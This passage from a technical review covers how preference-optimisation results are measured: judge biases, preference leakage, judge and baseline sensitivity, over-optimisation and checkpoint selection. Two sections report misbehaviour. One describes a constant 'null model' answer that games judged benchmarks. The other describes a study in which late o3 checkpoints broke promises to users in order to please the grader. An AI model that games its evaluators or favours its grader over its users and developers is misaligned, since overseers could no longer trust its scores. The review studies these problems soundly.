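Feuer and colleagues also asked judges for an overall preference and separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. They compared the resulting scores across a range of models, from the tiny OPT-125M to versions of GPT-4. Averaged over four judges, these were the correlations with the overall score:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
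|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges implicitly give style far more weight than other criteria. But each judge gave both the overall verdict and the verdicts on each criterion, so its overall preference for an answer may have influenced its verdict on style, rather than the reverse. Verdicts on style are particularly open to this influence because the criterion is vague.

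Using four judges doesn't solve this problem, because each judge rated everything. The wide range of models also raises the correlations, since a strong model tends to beat a weak one on both style and correctness. A better test would have one judge rate style alone and another give the overall verdict. The editing experiment is stronger evidence that style matters, because the researchers changed the style themselves.

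### A constant answer with a top score

Besides style, a judge can reward other things that don't make the answers better. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The best of Meng and colleagues' models, the SimPO model built on Gemma 2, scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2.

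A model can therefore score highly without giving any useful answers, even when the benchmark controls for length, so a high score on a judged benchmark does not by itself show that the model is good.

But the result is weak evidence of how published methods got their scores. The researchers deliberately constructed the null model's answer to deceive the judge, whereas DPO and SimPO train on preference pairs and produce models that respond to the prompt. Reading a few of the null model's outputs would reveal the problem, as would a mathematics test. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* warns that a dishonest developer could make cheating answers harder to spot, but that is a separate concern from whether ordinary training exploits the judge by accident.

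### When related models label the data and judge the test

Accidental exploitation is more likely when the labeller and the judge share biases. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels in UltraFeedback, and versions of GPT-4 judge AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. If GPT-4 rates answers with numbered lists higher than people do, DPO will train a model to write more of these lists, and a GPT-4 judge will then give those answers higher scores.

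Overlap between the labeller and the judge mainly inflates a model's gain over its SFT starting point. It can also distort a comparison between two losses if one fits the model more closely to the labeller's preferences. SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 even when PairRM had labelled the pairs, so direct overlap with the GPT-4 judge can't explain its whole lead, although PairRM's preferences may be similar to GPT-4's.

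*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such overlap. In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers trained a separate "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against each other.

To see how much a judge favours its own student, let W_own be the student's win rate under its teacher and W_other its win rate under the rival student's teacher. The leakage score is the average, over the two students, of

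$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - W_{\text{other}}}{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}$$

If each student wins 60% of comparisons with its own teacher as the judge and 40% with the other teacher as the judge, the leakage score is 20%. The table gives the scores for Mistral 7B students that learned from GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Training | Relation between data source and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
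|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| SFT | Same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| SFT | Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| DPO | Same model | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

The DPO result is the most relevant to preference optimisation. The students started from SFT on human-written data, and GPT-4o or Gemini only chose between two sampled answers. Leakage was much lower than with SFT, possibly because a label carries much less information about the labeller's style than a whole answer does.

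A leakage score of 5.2% corresponds to win rates of about 52.6% under the model's own labeller and 47.4% under the other. On AlpacaEval 2, the gap of 2.7 points is about one standard error if the two judges' results are independent, so there may have been no leakage. The gap of 7.7 points on Arena-Hard is about 2.4 standard errors.

UltraFeedback's labeller and AlpacaEval 2's judge are different but related models. Li and colleagues did not test this combination with DPO, but their SFT results suggest that leakage would be smaller than if the labeller and judge were the same model. Leakage would then explain little of the 13-point gain from SFT to SimPO on Mistral-Base, but it could matter when comparing two losses whose scores differ by only a point.

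Leakage was also close to zero in some comparisons. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 supplied both the answers and the judgements, the SFT students' average leakage was −0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen 2.5 14B. How much two judges' preferences differ apparently depends on which pair is compared.

Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove features of style, format or wording while keeping the meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing the original style reduced leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the original format reduced it to 9.8%. This suggests that surface features account for much of the bias. But removing distinctive wording also reduced leakage, to 11.2%, so part of the fall may come from having one model rewrite every answer.

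They also tested remedies on human-labelled comparisons in which GPT-4 judged answers from models, such as Vicuna, that had been trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4 wrongly favoured these models more often than it wrongly favoured their competitors, by 17.8 percentage points. Paraphrasing the answers did not help here, leaving a gap of 18.7 points. A statistical adjustment fitted on a separate held-out set reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

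Using a labeller related to the judge doesn't guarantee a high score. Geng and colleagues found that a model trained with GPT-4o's labels did unexpectedly badly on AlpacaEval 2. Its answers were around 200 characters longer than those of a model trained on pairs in which the larger model's answer always counted as better. Geng and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's length correction penalised it. But the correction should only remove the advantage of length, so longer answers of equal quality should not score lower unless the regression overcorrects.

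### Changing the judge and its instructions

The simplest way to check whether a result depends on the judge is to give the same answers to another judge. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) did this with a fixed set of answers from GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline model, o3-mini, to the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Yorke reran the default judge, GPT-4.1, with its default instructions and with changed ones, and also tried other judges. The outcome on each prompt was a win, tie or loss.

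| Change to the judging | Effect on the overall score | Prompts with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None, just another run | Varied by about 1 point | 21.2% |
| Describe the task as coding assistance | Rose by 0.47 | 23.3% |
| Put accuracy before other criteria | Fell by 0.49 | 26.9% |
| Ask for a verdict without reasoning | Fell by 4.09 | 41.6% |
| Use Gemini 2.5 Flash | Moved by 0.18 | 38.3% |
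| Use Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fell by 3.97 | 35.0% |

The results for the two replacement judges come from an earlier experiment, so they are less directly comparable with the rest. The prompt that asked for a verdict without reasoning also left out other instructions, such as the one to write a reference answer first.

Even when the overall score hardly moved, many individual verdicts changed in opposite directions and largely cancelled out. Between the default judge's first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. These changes have little effect on a comparison of average scores, but they matter a great deal to a team that uses individual verdicts as training labels.

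The four-point shifts are about as large as many of the leads that one preference loss has over another. Such a lead could still remain after a change of judge, since the new judge might lower both methods' scores equally. To find out, a team would have to score both models with the new judge and compare the leads.

Comparisons between more models show that rankings change with the judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested ten models with four judges on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and listed 15 expected results of the form "model A beats model B". Twelve held in all ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, but only eight held with every judge that evaluated them. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the two Claude Sonnet judges disagreed on the order of 18 to 29% of model pairs, although a length limit that cut off some answers may have affected these figures.

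Changing the judge can change the margins between models even when their ranking stays the same. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, each used as a judge, ranked five models identically. But Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 7.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 15.1 points with Claude 3 Opus as judge and 2.0 points with Mistral Large as judge.

Adding prompts can't remove this dependence. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, separates real differences between models from disagreement among judges about particular models. With V_model for the variance of the former and V_judge for that of the latter, the reliability of a single judge's scores approaches

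$$\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{judge}}}$$

as the number of prompts grows. V_judge shrinks only when more judges take part. With six current judges grading answers singly, the limit was 0.80 on MT-Bench prompts. In a test with 11 models and pairwise comparisons in both orders, it was 0.986, high enough for one judge to suffice.

This limit, like the correlation between two benchmarks, would be lower for fine-tunes of one model, because their quality varies less. If the standard deviation of quality fell from 15 points to 2 and the judges disagreed as much as before, the limit would drop from 0.986 to about 0.56. Judges may disagree less about similar models, so the limit could be higher than 0.56. Even so, a second judge is more useful for comparing DPO with SimPO than for comparing a weak model with a strong one.

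The second judge should preferably come from another model family. In a panel of open-weight judges, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between families as within them, so two versions of GPT-4 give a less independent check than GPT-4 and Claude. Agreement between families still doesn't prove quality, because all the judges may share a bias towards polished or detailed answers.

A preference-optimisation study can check its results with a second judge without any retraining. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) compares a new DPO variant with ordinary DPO on 7,220 prompts, using JudgeLM-13B as the judge. Most comparisons were ties, and GPT-4o as a second judge also found no clear difference. Both judges found that the variant beat another method, MODPO. GPT-4o preferred the variant in 44.9% of cases and MODPO in 3.9%. The second judge's agreement makes both the lack of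 improvement over DPO and the lead over MODPO more credible.

Absolute grades are harder to compare across studies. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten judges on tasks that included marking answers to 600 questions as right or wrong. Changing the design rarely affected the judges' accuracy, but switching models changed their leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. We therefore learn little by comparing a new method's grade from one judge with an old method's grade from another.

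### Changing the baseline, the order and the questions

Feuer and colleagues found that the baseline model and the judge's instructions were the most influential choices in Arena-Hard. Replacing the questions with ones from non-technical forums such as AskHistorians had little effect on the ranking. This is surprising for a benchmark of carefully selected technical problems, and suggests that the judges reward qualities that depend little on the subject. The small effect may also reflect large differences in ability between the models.

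AlpacaEval's regression can predict scores against a different baseline without new judgements. But it gives each model a general strength and adjusts for the difficulty of each instruction, so it can miss cases in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Testing the predictions requires new comparisons. The most informative baseline for testing whether SimPO improves on DPO is the DPO model.

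A judge's choice can also depend on the order of the answers. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between two answers, then swapped their order. Its choices were inconsistent on 58.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons and 50.7% of Arena-Hard comparisons. They used a short prompt that allowed no reasoning, so other set-ups may be more consistent. Anand found that a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Judging every pair in both orders cancels a consistent position bias, while randomising the order removes it only on average.

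### Repeated tries and close variants

A single answer to a single version of each prompt can hide unstable performance. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models on 136 groups of four closely related questions, with six answers to each question. The questions are easy for people, and an automated grader compares the answers with a reference. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four drawn without replacement are all correct is

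$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

With five correct answers, this is 5/15, or 33%, although the ordinary accuracy is 83%. Multiplying the probabilities for the four questions gives the chance that all 16 sampled answers in the group are correct.

GPT-6.2 Sol answered 97.3% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86.9% on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure. The second gap is larger largely because small error rates add up over 16 answers.

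Changing the wording or details of a question had little effect on the averages but mattered for some individual questions. Among the best 12 models, consistency on the original questions and on their variants differed by at most 4.5 points. But in one group of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant while mostly solving the other three. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants that at least one model had failed during development, so ordinary prompts would probably cause fewer such failures.

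A team could test a preference-optimisation gain the same way, by writing several versions of each AlpacaEval prompt, sampling several answers from the DPO and SimPO models, and reporting SimPO's lead separately for each version. Requiring a model to win every time would make little sense, because even a model as good as the baseline loses half its comparisons. If SimPO led by four points on the original wording and one point on the variants, the developers may have fitted their choices to the original prompts.

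## How scores move during a training run

Sampling more answers measures one model more reliably, but a training run produces many models, and a published score usually belongs to just one checkpoint. The score would have been different a few hundred steps earlier or later. Some of that variation is noise, and some may be over-optimisation, in which quality peaks and then falls while the training objective keeps improving. Both allow researchers to pick a flattering checkpoint, and can make one loss function look better than another only because the two runs stopped at different points.

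### Over-optimisation of a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in the older procedure, where developers train a language model against a separate reward model. Paying people to compare enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, and then optimised a language model against a proxy.

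The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more labels led to better gold scores, but the size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from the optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, the term from which DPO's β derives. Changing the penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made the score level off sooner, so it worked like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to their settings.

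### The same pattern without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the language model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether quality still peaks and then falls. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. SLiC stops pushing two answers apart once the preferred one leads by a set margin. Seven values of β for each loss and model size gave 63 runs, each lasting one epoch (one pass over the data). The researchers also tested four evenly spaced intermediate checkpoints. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

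For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Most runs of the 6.9B model with weak KL constraints (low values of β) did best within the first quarter of the epoch and then got worse. The checkpoints are too far apart to locate the peak more exactly.

The decline in performance varied with the loss and the model size. The 1B model moved much further from its reference model than the larger ones did, and its performance began to decline almost immediately. IPO generally kept the KL divergence lower than DPO and SLiC did at the same β, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. A comparison of IPO with DPO at the end of an epoch could therefore favour IPO partly because the DPO model's performance had already peaked.

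GPT-4's judgments were a proxy for true quality, so part of the decline could reflect GPT-4's biases. Longer summaries can't be the whole cause, though, because adding a length penalty to the 2.8B model's loss did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends with Gemma 2 2B and with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

### Where the curve peaks

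Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for the gold score in reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

R is the gain over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The constants a and b depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. The formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite. Rafailov and colleagues fitted it to their win rates and were somewhat surprised to find that it described them well.

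The peak lies where the slope is zero:

$$R'(d) = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\,a/b - 1}$$

The maximum gain, reached at d*, is b × d*. The gain falls to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e times d*, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

With the invented values a = 15 and b = 6, and gains measured in points of win rate, the gain peaks at 26.9 points when d* = exp(1.5) = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20. The table shows the gain on both sides of the peak.

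| KL divergence | d | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 25.6 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 26.9 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 24.9 |
| 80 | 8.94 | 16.6 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

The curve is flat near its peak, with gains within about two points of the maximum anywhere between a KL divergence of 10 and 40, so a benchmark with a standard error of 1.5 points could hardly locate the peak. Losses grow quickly at higher divergences. A run that ends at 80 scores 10 points lower than one on the same curve that ends at 20, and this gap is larger than SimPO's largest lead over DPO in the original comparison.

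The exact shape beyond the peak is less certain. The formula halved the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. That is the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here the gain falls to zero at twice the value of d at which it peaks, rather than at e times that value. The win rates therefore support a rise and fall in quality, but they don't establish how fast it drops after the peak.

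### Why the training loss misses the peak

Rafailov and colleagues checked whether the training loss or the implicit reward accuracy could show when quality starts to fall, so that a team could stop training there without looking at any benchmark. DPO's implicit reward for an answer is β times the log-ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward.

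With DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among IPO models of the same size. The loss did not predict the win rate any better than this accuracy did.

One reason is that both statistics depend only on answers in the dataset, whereas the judge reads answers the model writes. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt each start with a probability of 2%. Training lowers the preferred answer to 1% and the rejected one to 0.2%. The pair now ranks correctly, and with β = 0.1 its loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62. But the combined probability of the two answers has dropped by 2.8 percentage points, and the loss is the same whichever other answers gained that probability. Those answers may be better or worse than both. Rafailov and colleagues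 likewise attribute over-optimisation to a training problem with too few constraints.

A fall in the probability of preferred answers is also an unreliable warning. The reference model has usually been trained on those answers during SFT, so a model that moves away from it tends to make them less probable. In the experiments, win rates improved as this probability fell, and dropped only once it fell past a certain point.

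Mahadik's finding that validation loss only weakly predicts benchmark scores is consistent with this. To find a good stopping point, a team has to judge the model's generated answers. It can use separate prompts for this, but the benchmark it plans to report is already set up and produces the score that readers will see, so the team may be tempted to choose the checkpoint that scores highest on it.

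### Choosing a checkpoint with 19 test cases

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, Microsoft, November 2026) describes checkpoint selection in unusual detail. The team trained models that suggest code edits as a programmer types. They used reinforcement learning with a language model as grader, not preference optimisation, but choosing a checkpoint involves the same difficulty.

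One checkpoint every 100 steps was tested on 19 hand-picked cases, and a language model marked each case as a pass or a fail. Around promising checkpoints, the tests were more frequent, down to about every tenth step. In the two runs that produced the released models, scores ranged from 14 to 19 out of 19. Each released checkpoint had the highest score in its run.

Chance alone could produce most of this range. Suppose a model passes each case with a probability of 90%, and further training changes nothing. Its expected score is 17.1, with a standard deviation of

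$$\sqrt{19 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} = 1.3$$

cases, or about 7 percentage points. It passes all 19 cases with a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. If a team tests 20 such checkpoints and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

$$1 - (1 - 0.135)^{20} \approx 0.95$$

There is a 51% chance that at least one of the 20 scores 14 or lower. The best of the 20 would score 18.9 on average, which overstates the model's true pass rate by 1.8 cases, or almost 10 percentage points.

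The real noise was probably smaller. Some cases are easier than others, which reduces the variance, and neighbouring checkpoints are not independent. Each run had an unbroken stretch of checkpoints that scored 18 or more. The unchanging model would score that high only 42% of the time, so a long stretch would suggest some of the improvement was real.

Scores on the 19 cases were also a poor predictor of success with users. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with the results of nine randomised experiments in which programmers used candidate models. The rank correlation between the scores and the amount of suggested code that users accepted and kept was 0.13 after 30 seconds and 0.06 after five minutes. Nine experiments are too few to rule out a moderate relation, especially since most of the candidates had been through the same filter.

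Gong and colleagues used the 19 cases only as a first filter against known failures, followed by four larger benchmarks, internal testing and the experiments with users. They still caution that they chose the released models from 24 candidates partly by the experimental results they report, which can inflate the reported effects. A paper that selects a checkpoint by its AlpacaEval 2 score and then reports that score has the same problem, without any of the later checks.

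### Peaks and dips on other tests

The best checkpoint for one test may do poorly on another. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train three small models on puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. They tested the checkpoints on new puzzles with familiar rules and on ARC-AGI, an established puzzle set outside the training distribution.

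Scores on ARC-AGI sometimes peaked and then fell while accuracy on the familiar rules was still rising. One model solved 2% of the ARC-AGI puzzles after 15 and 20 epochs but only 0.25% after 25. Another did best after epochs 1 and 5, with lower scores in between.

These figures are weak evidence of over-optimisation because they are so low. The scores are consistent with a test set of 400 puzzles, so a drop from 2% to 0.25% would mean seven fewer solved. No model exceeded 3.5%, and the experiment did not measure variation between training seeds. Nishat and colleagues also note that they identified the peaks only after seeing the results.

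Stopping early can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding later gains on other tests. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, again with SFT. After one epoch, the model was much better at mathematics but had improved little on some other tests and got worse on others. Over eight epochs, several scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above those of the starting model.

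A comparison of three schedules, each 640 steps long, tested whether the number of steps explained the recovery. Two of the schedules process about the same total number of examples, while the third uses batches eight times as large.

| Test | Before training | 20,480 problems, one epoch | 2,500 problems, eight epochs | 20,480 problems, eight epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.7 | 48.0 | 61.7 | 66.0 |
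| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 37.5 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 44.1 | 46.8 | 59.9 | 63.3 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 64.2 | 59.8 | 63.4 | 68.9 |

The IFEval score fell by 4.4 points with one epoch of training but rose by 4.7 with eight epochs on the same problems. A team that tested only the one-epoch model would conclude that this training harms instruction following. Training repeatedly on a small set of problems also worked better than training once on each of many problems.

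Scores do not always recover; InternLM2.5-20B's IFEval score fell from 51.1 before the eight-epoch training to 46.9 after it. Training on low-quality solutions lowered most scores, and even the successful runs made models less safe. Sixteen epochs at a high, constant learning rate caused a broad late decline, including in mathematics.

Rafailov and colleagues describe no comparable recovery in preference optimisation. The difference may come from the training data, since long worked solutions are hard to imitate and take many repetitions to learn. But the SFT results are a reason not to stop training automatically at the first drop in a score or judge a method by a short run alone.

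### Later checkpoints that side with the grader

A rising score can also hide a change in why the model behaves as it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They wanted to know how far the model does what it believes its grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users or developers. When the grader rewards what the developers want, scores can't distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that follows the developers' wishes, because both behave the same way.

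Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents that set the grader's rewards against the preferences of OpenAI's leadership. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the two are reversed. They then tested both copies on a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

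| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage is based on about 300 attempts, so sampling noise can't explain the growth of the gap. The model also became more likely to follow the grader on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Its tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, increased during training. There was little change when the documents described a conflict between other parties, such as users and developers.

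The method also gave the right answer when tested on models that researchers had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. Still, the o3 results come from a single run, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

These findings may not carry over to preference optimisation, because standard DPO learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs and no grader scores the model's new answers during training. If a similar shift did occur, the last checkpoints would show the largest gains under a judge that shares the labeller's preferences. Scoring early and late checkpoints with a second judge or an answer key could reveal the shift.

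### How much late checkpoints vary

Scores also rise and fall between neighbouring checkpoints without any lasting trend. The most detailed measurements come from pretraining. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested the last 30 checkpoints of billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge science questions and found that accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points.

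A benchmark's noise here is the standard deviation of its scores at the last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. If five checkpoints score 40, 42, 41, 43 and 39, the average is 41, the standard deviation is 1.58 and the noise is 3.9%.

Measuring the noise between checkpoints requires no extra training. Benchmarks with more of this noise also varied more between runs with different starting weights (R² = 0.82) or data orders (R² = 0.86). These correlations don't mean that the spread within a run is as large as the spread between runs, so late checkpoints can't replace new training seeds.

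Noise matters most when the models under comparison are close together. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. They used small models to predict which pretraining data would work best for larger ones. The success of these predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratio of signal to noise, but was not closely related to either alone. Among fine-tunes of one base model, the signal is usually low.

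Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, used the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next:

$$\mathrm{MTV} = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}\big|L_{t+1} - L_t\big|$$

Here L_t is the score at checkpoint t and m is the number of checkpoints. Scores of 40, 43, 41 and 44 change by 3, 2 and 3 points, so the mean total variation (MTV) is 2.7. Nishida and colleagues calculated it only for the last fifth of the checkpoints, because developers usually evaluate and choose models at that stage.

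Among models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, the larger ones' scores did not consistently vary less during training. The models kept switching between right and wrong answers on many questions long after the early phase of training. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger model's last checkpoint is representative.

### Fixing the stopping point in advance

The simplest way to avoid picking a lucky checkpoint is to decide before training which one to report, such as the last one after a single epoch. However, the rule may suit one method better than another. RainbowPO had a clear lead over SimPO only after three epochs, so a one-epoch rule and a three-epoch rule would have supported different conclusions.

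Comparisons between methods are fairer when training length is treated as a hyperparameter and tuned separately for each method, on prompts outside the reported benchmark. Each checkpoint tested then counts as another try, so a search over 24 configurations with five checkpoints each produces 120 scores. The highest of these will overstate the true win rate by more than the best of 24 would, but by less than the best of 120 unrelated models, because checkpoints from the same run are similar.

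### Averaging late checkpoints

Averaging scores over several late checkpoints makes the result depend less on any one of them. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference this can make. The study tested whether a short warm-up on artificial bracket sequences improves later pretraining, using 12 combinations of model size and training data. It compared models with and without the warm-up at six checkpoints in the second half of training.

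On the average of ten ordinary benchmarks, the last checkpoint and the six-checkpoint average always agreed on whether the warm-up helped. On BLiMP, a grammar test, they disagreed in six of the 12 combinations. The table shows some of the effects, in points.

| Model and data | Test | Effect at the last checkpoint | Average effect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500M, SmolLM3 data | BLiMP | +2.93 | −0.28 | 2.02 |
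| 3B, OLMo 3 data | BLiMP | −1.96 | +0.05 | 1.67 |
| 3B, C4 data | BLiMP | +3.76 | +1.66 | 1.77 |
| 500M, SmolLM3 data | Ten benchmarks | +2.64 | +0.98 | 0.94 |
| 1B, C4 data | Ten benchmarks | +2.94 | +2.23 | 0.73 |

With the smallest model and the SmolLM3 data, BLiMP scores were almost three points higher with the warm-up at the last checkpoint, but they were higher at only two of the six checkpoints overall. Reporting only the last checkpoint would have shown a gain that was absent at most of the others.

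Yamaguchi and colleagues call a gain stable if its average exceeds its standard deviation across the checkpoints. This criterion is useful for describing a single run, but it is not a significance test. If the six effects were independent, an average equal to the standard deviation would be 2.4 standard errors above zero. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so the evidence is weaker than that.

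Heineman and colleagues averaged the scores of late checkpoints for both small and large models. Based on the average of 30 tasks, results for the two sizes then agreed on the better of two pretraining datasets in 71.3% of cases, up from 68.9% without averaging. In unfinished runs, smoothed scores also predicted the final ranking better than a single checkpoint's score at almost every point in training.

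A team can also average the checkpoints' weights instead of their scores, which produces a single model it can release. Nishida and colleagues did this with the latest 2 to 20 checkpoints of their 13B model. The overall score rose from 0.477 to as much as 0.483, and its standard deviation across late training fell from 0.006 to 0.004. Successive averages share most of their checkpoints, which explains some of the drop in standard deviation but not the higher score. The higher score suggests that the merged model is slightly better than the individual checkpoints.

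These three studies concern pretraining, where late checkpoints differ little. A preference optimisation run may be past its peak by the end, in which case the average score of its late checkpoints will be lower than its best score. That average is the right figure for a developer who plans to train to the end, but it understates what the method could achieve if training stopped at a better point. When the learning rate falls sharply at the end of a run, the last checkpoint may also be a real improvement on those before it.

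### Reporting the drop from the peak

Publishing both the highest and final scores of a run shows readers how much the result depends on when training stops. For example, if DPO peaks at 27 and ends at 18, while IPO peaks at 25 and ends at 24, IPO is safer for a developer who can't test every checkpoint, even though its peak is lower.

Even a run with no real decline will show some drop from its peak to its final score, because the peak is the highest of several noisy scores. Suppose five checkpoints all have a true AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 25%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. On average, the highest score will be 1.3 points above the final one. A team can remove this bias by picking the peak checkpoint on one half of the prompts and measuring the drop on the other half.

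### Comparing methods at equal KL divergence

Runs with the same number of steps can end at very different distances from the reference model. Comparing them at the same KL divergence prevents a method from looking worse merely because it moved further. In the invented example with a = 15 and b = 6, this comparison would remove the 10-point gap between the runs that ended at KL divergences of 20 and 80, because both runs follow the same curve.

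However, equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses up far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. For best-of-n, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

so picking the best of 1,000 answers costs only 5.9, and the best of 60,000 only 10. A model can also move a long way in directions that have nothing to do with the reward, or change its behaviour considerably with a small, well-aimed move. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different algorithms optimise.

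DPO and SimPO are more alike than reinforcement learning and best-of-n, since both train the same starting model on the same pairs. But SimPO's loss has no reference model, and its win rate may change differently for the same KL divergence. Comparing the methods at a single KL divergence could favour either one, depending on which value the researchers pick. Plotting the win rate against d for several checkpoints and values of β is more informative. If SimPO's curve lies above DPO's over the whole range, its lead does not depend on where the runs stopped. If the curves coincide, the methods differ only in how far each had moved from the starting model when it was measured.

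## Results on held-out suites and live human votes

Choosing a stopping point on separate prompts guards against only one kind of selection. A team also chooses its data, loss and hyperparameters, often by watching the same dozen benchmarks for months. The most direct check on all these choices is a held-out suite, a second set of benchmarks that nobody on the team looks at until every training decision is final. Luck still affects the held-out scores, but the team can't have adapted its choices to them.

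A gain that appears on the development suite but not on the held-out suite may still be real but narrow, because the two suites may measure different abilities. The comparison is easiest to interpret when each held-out test has a matching development test for the same skill.

### Tülu 3's paired tests

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used this design for a family of open chat models. They trained Llama 3.1 with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. They used a development suite to guide their decisions and did not look at the scores on seven "unseen" benchmarks until the end. The unseen suite covered every skill they had targeted except safety.

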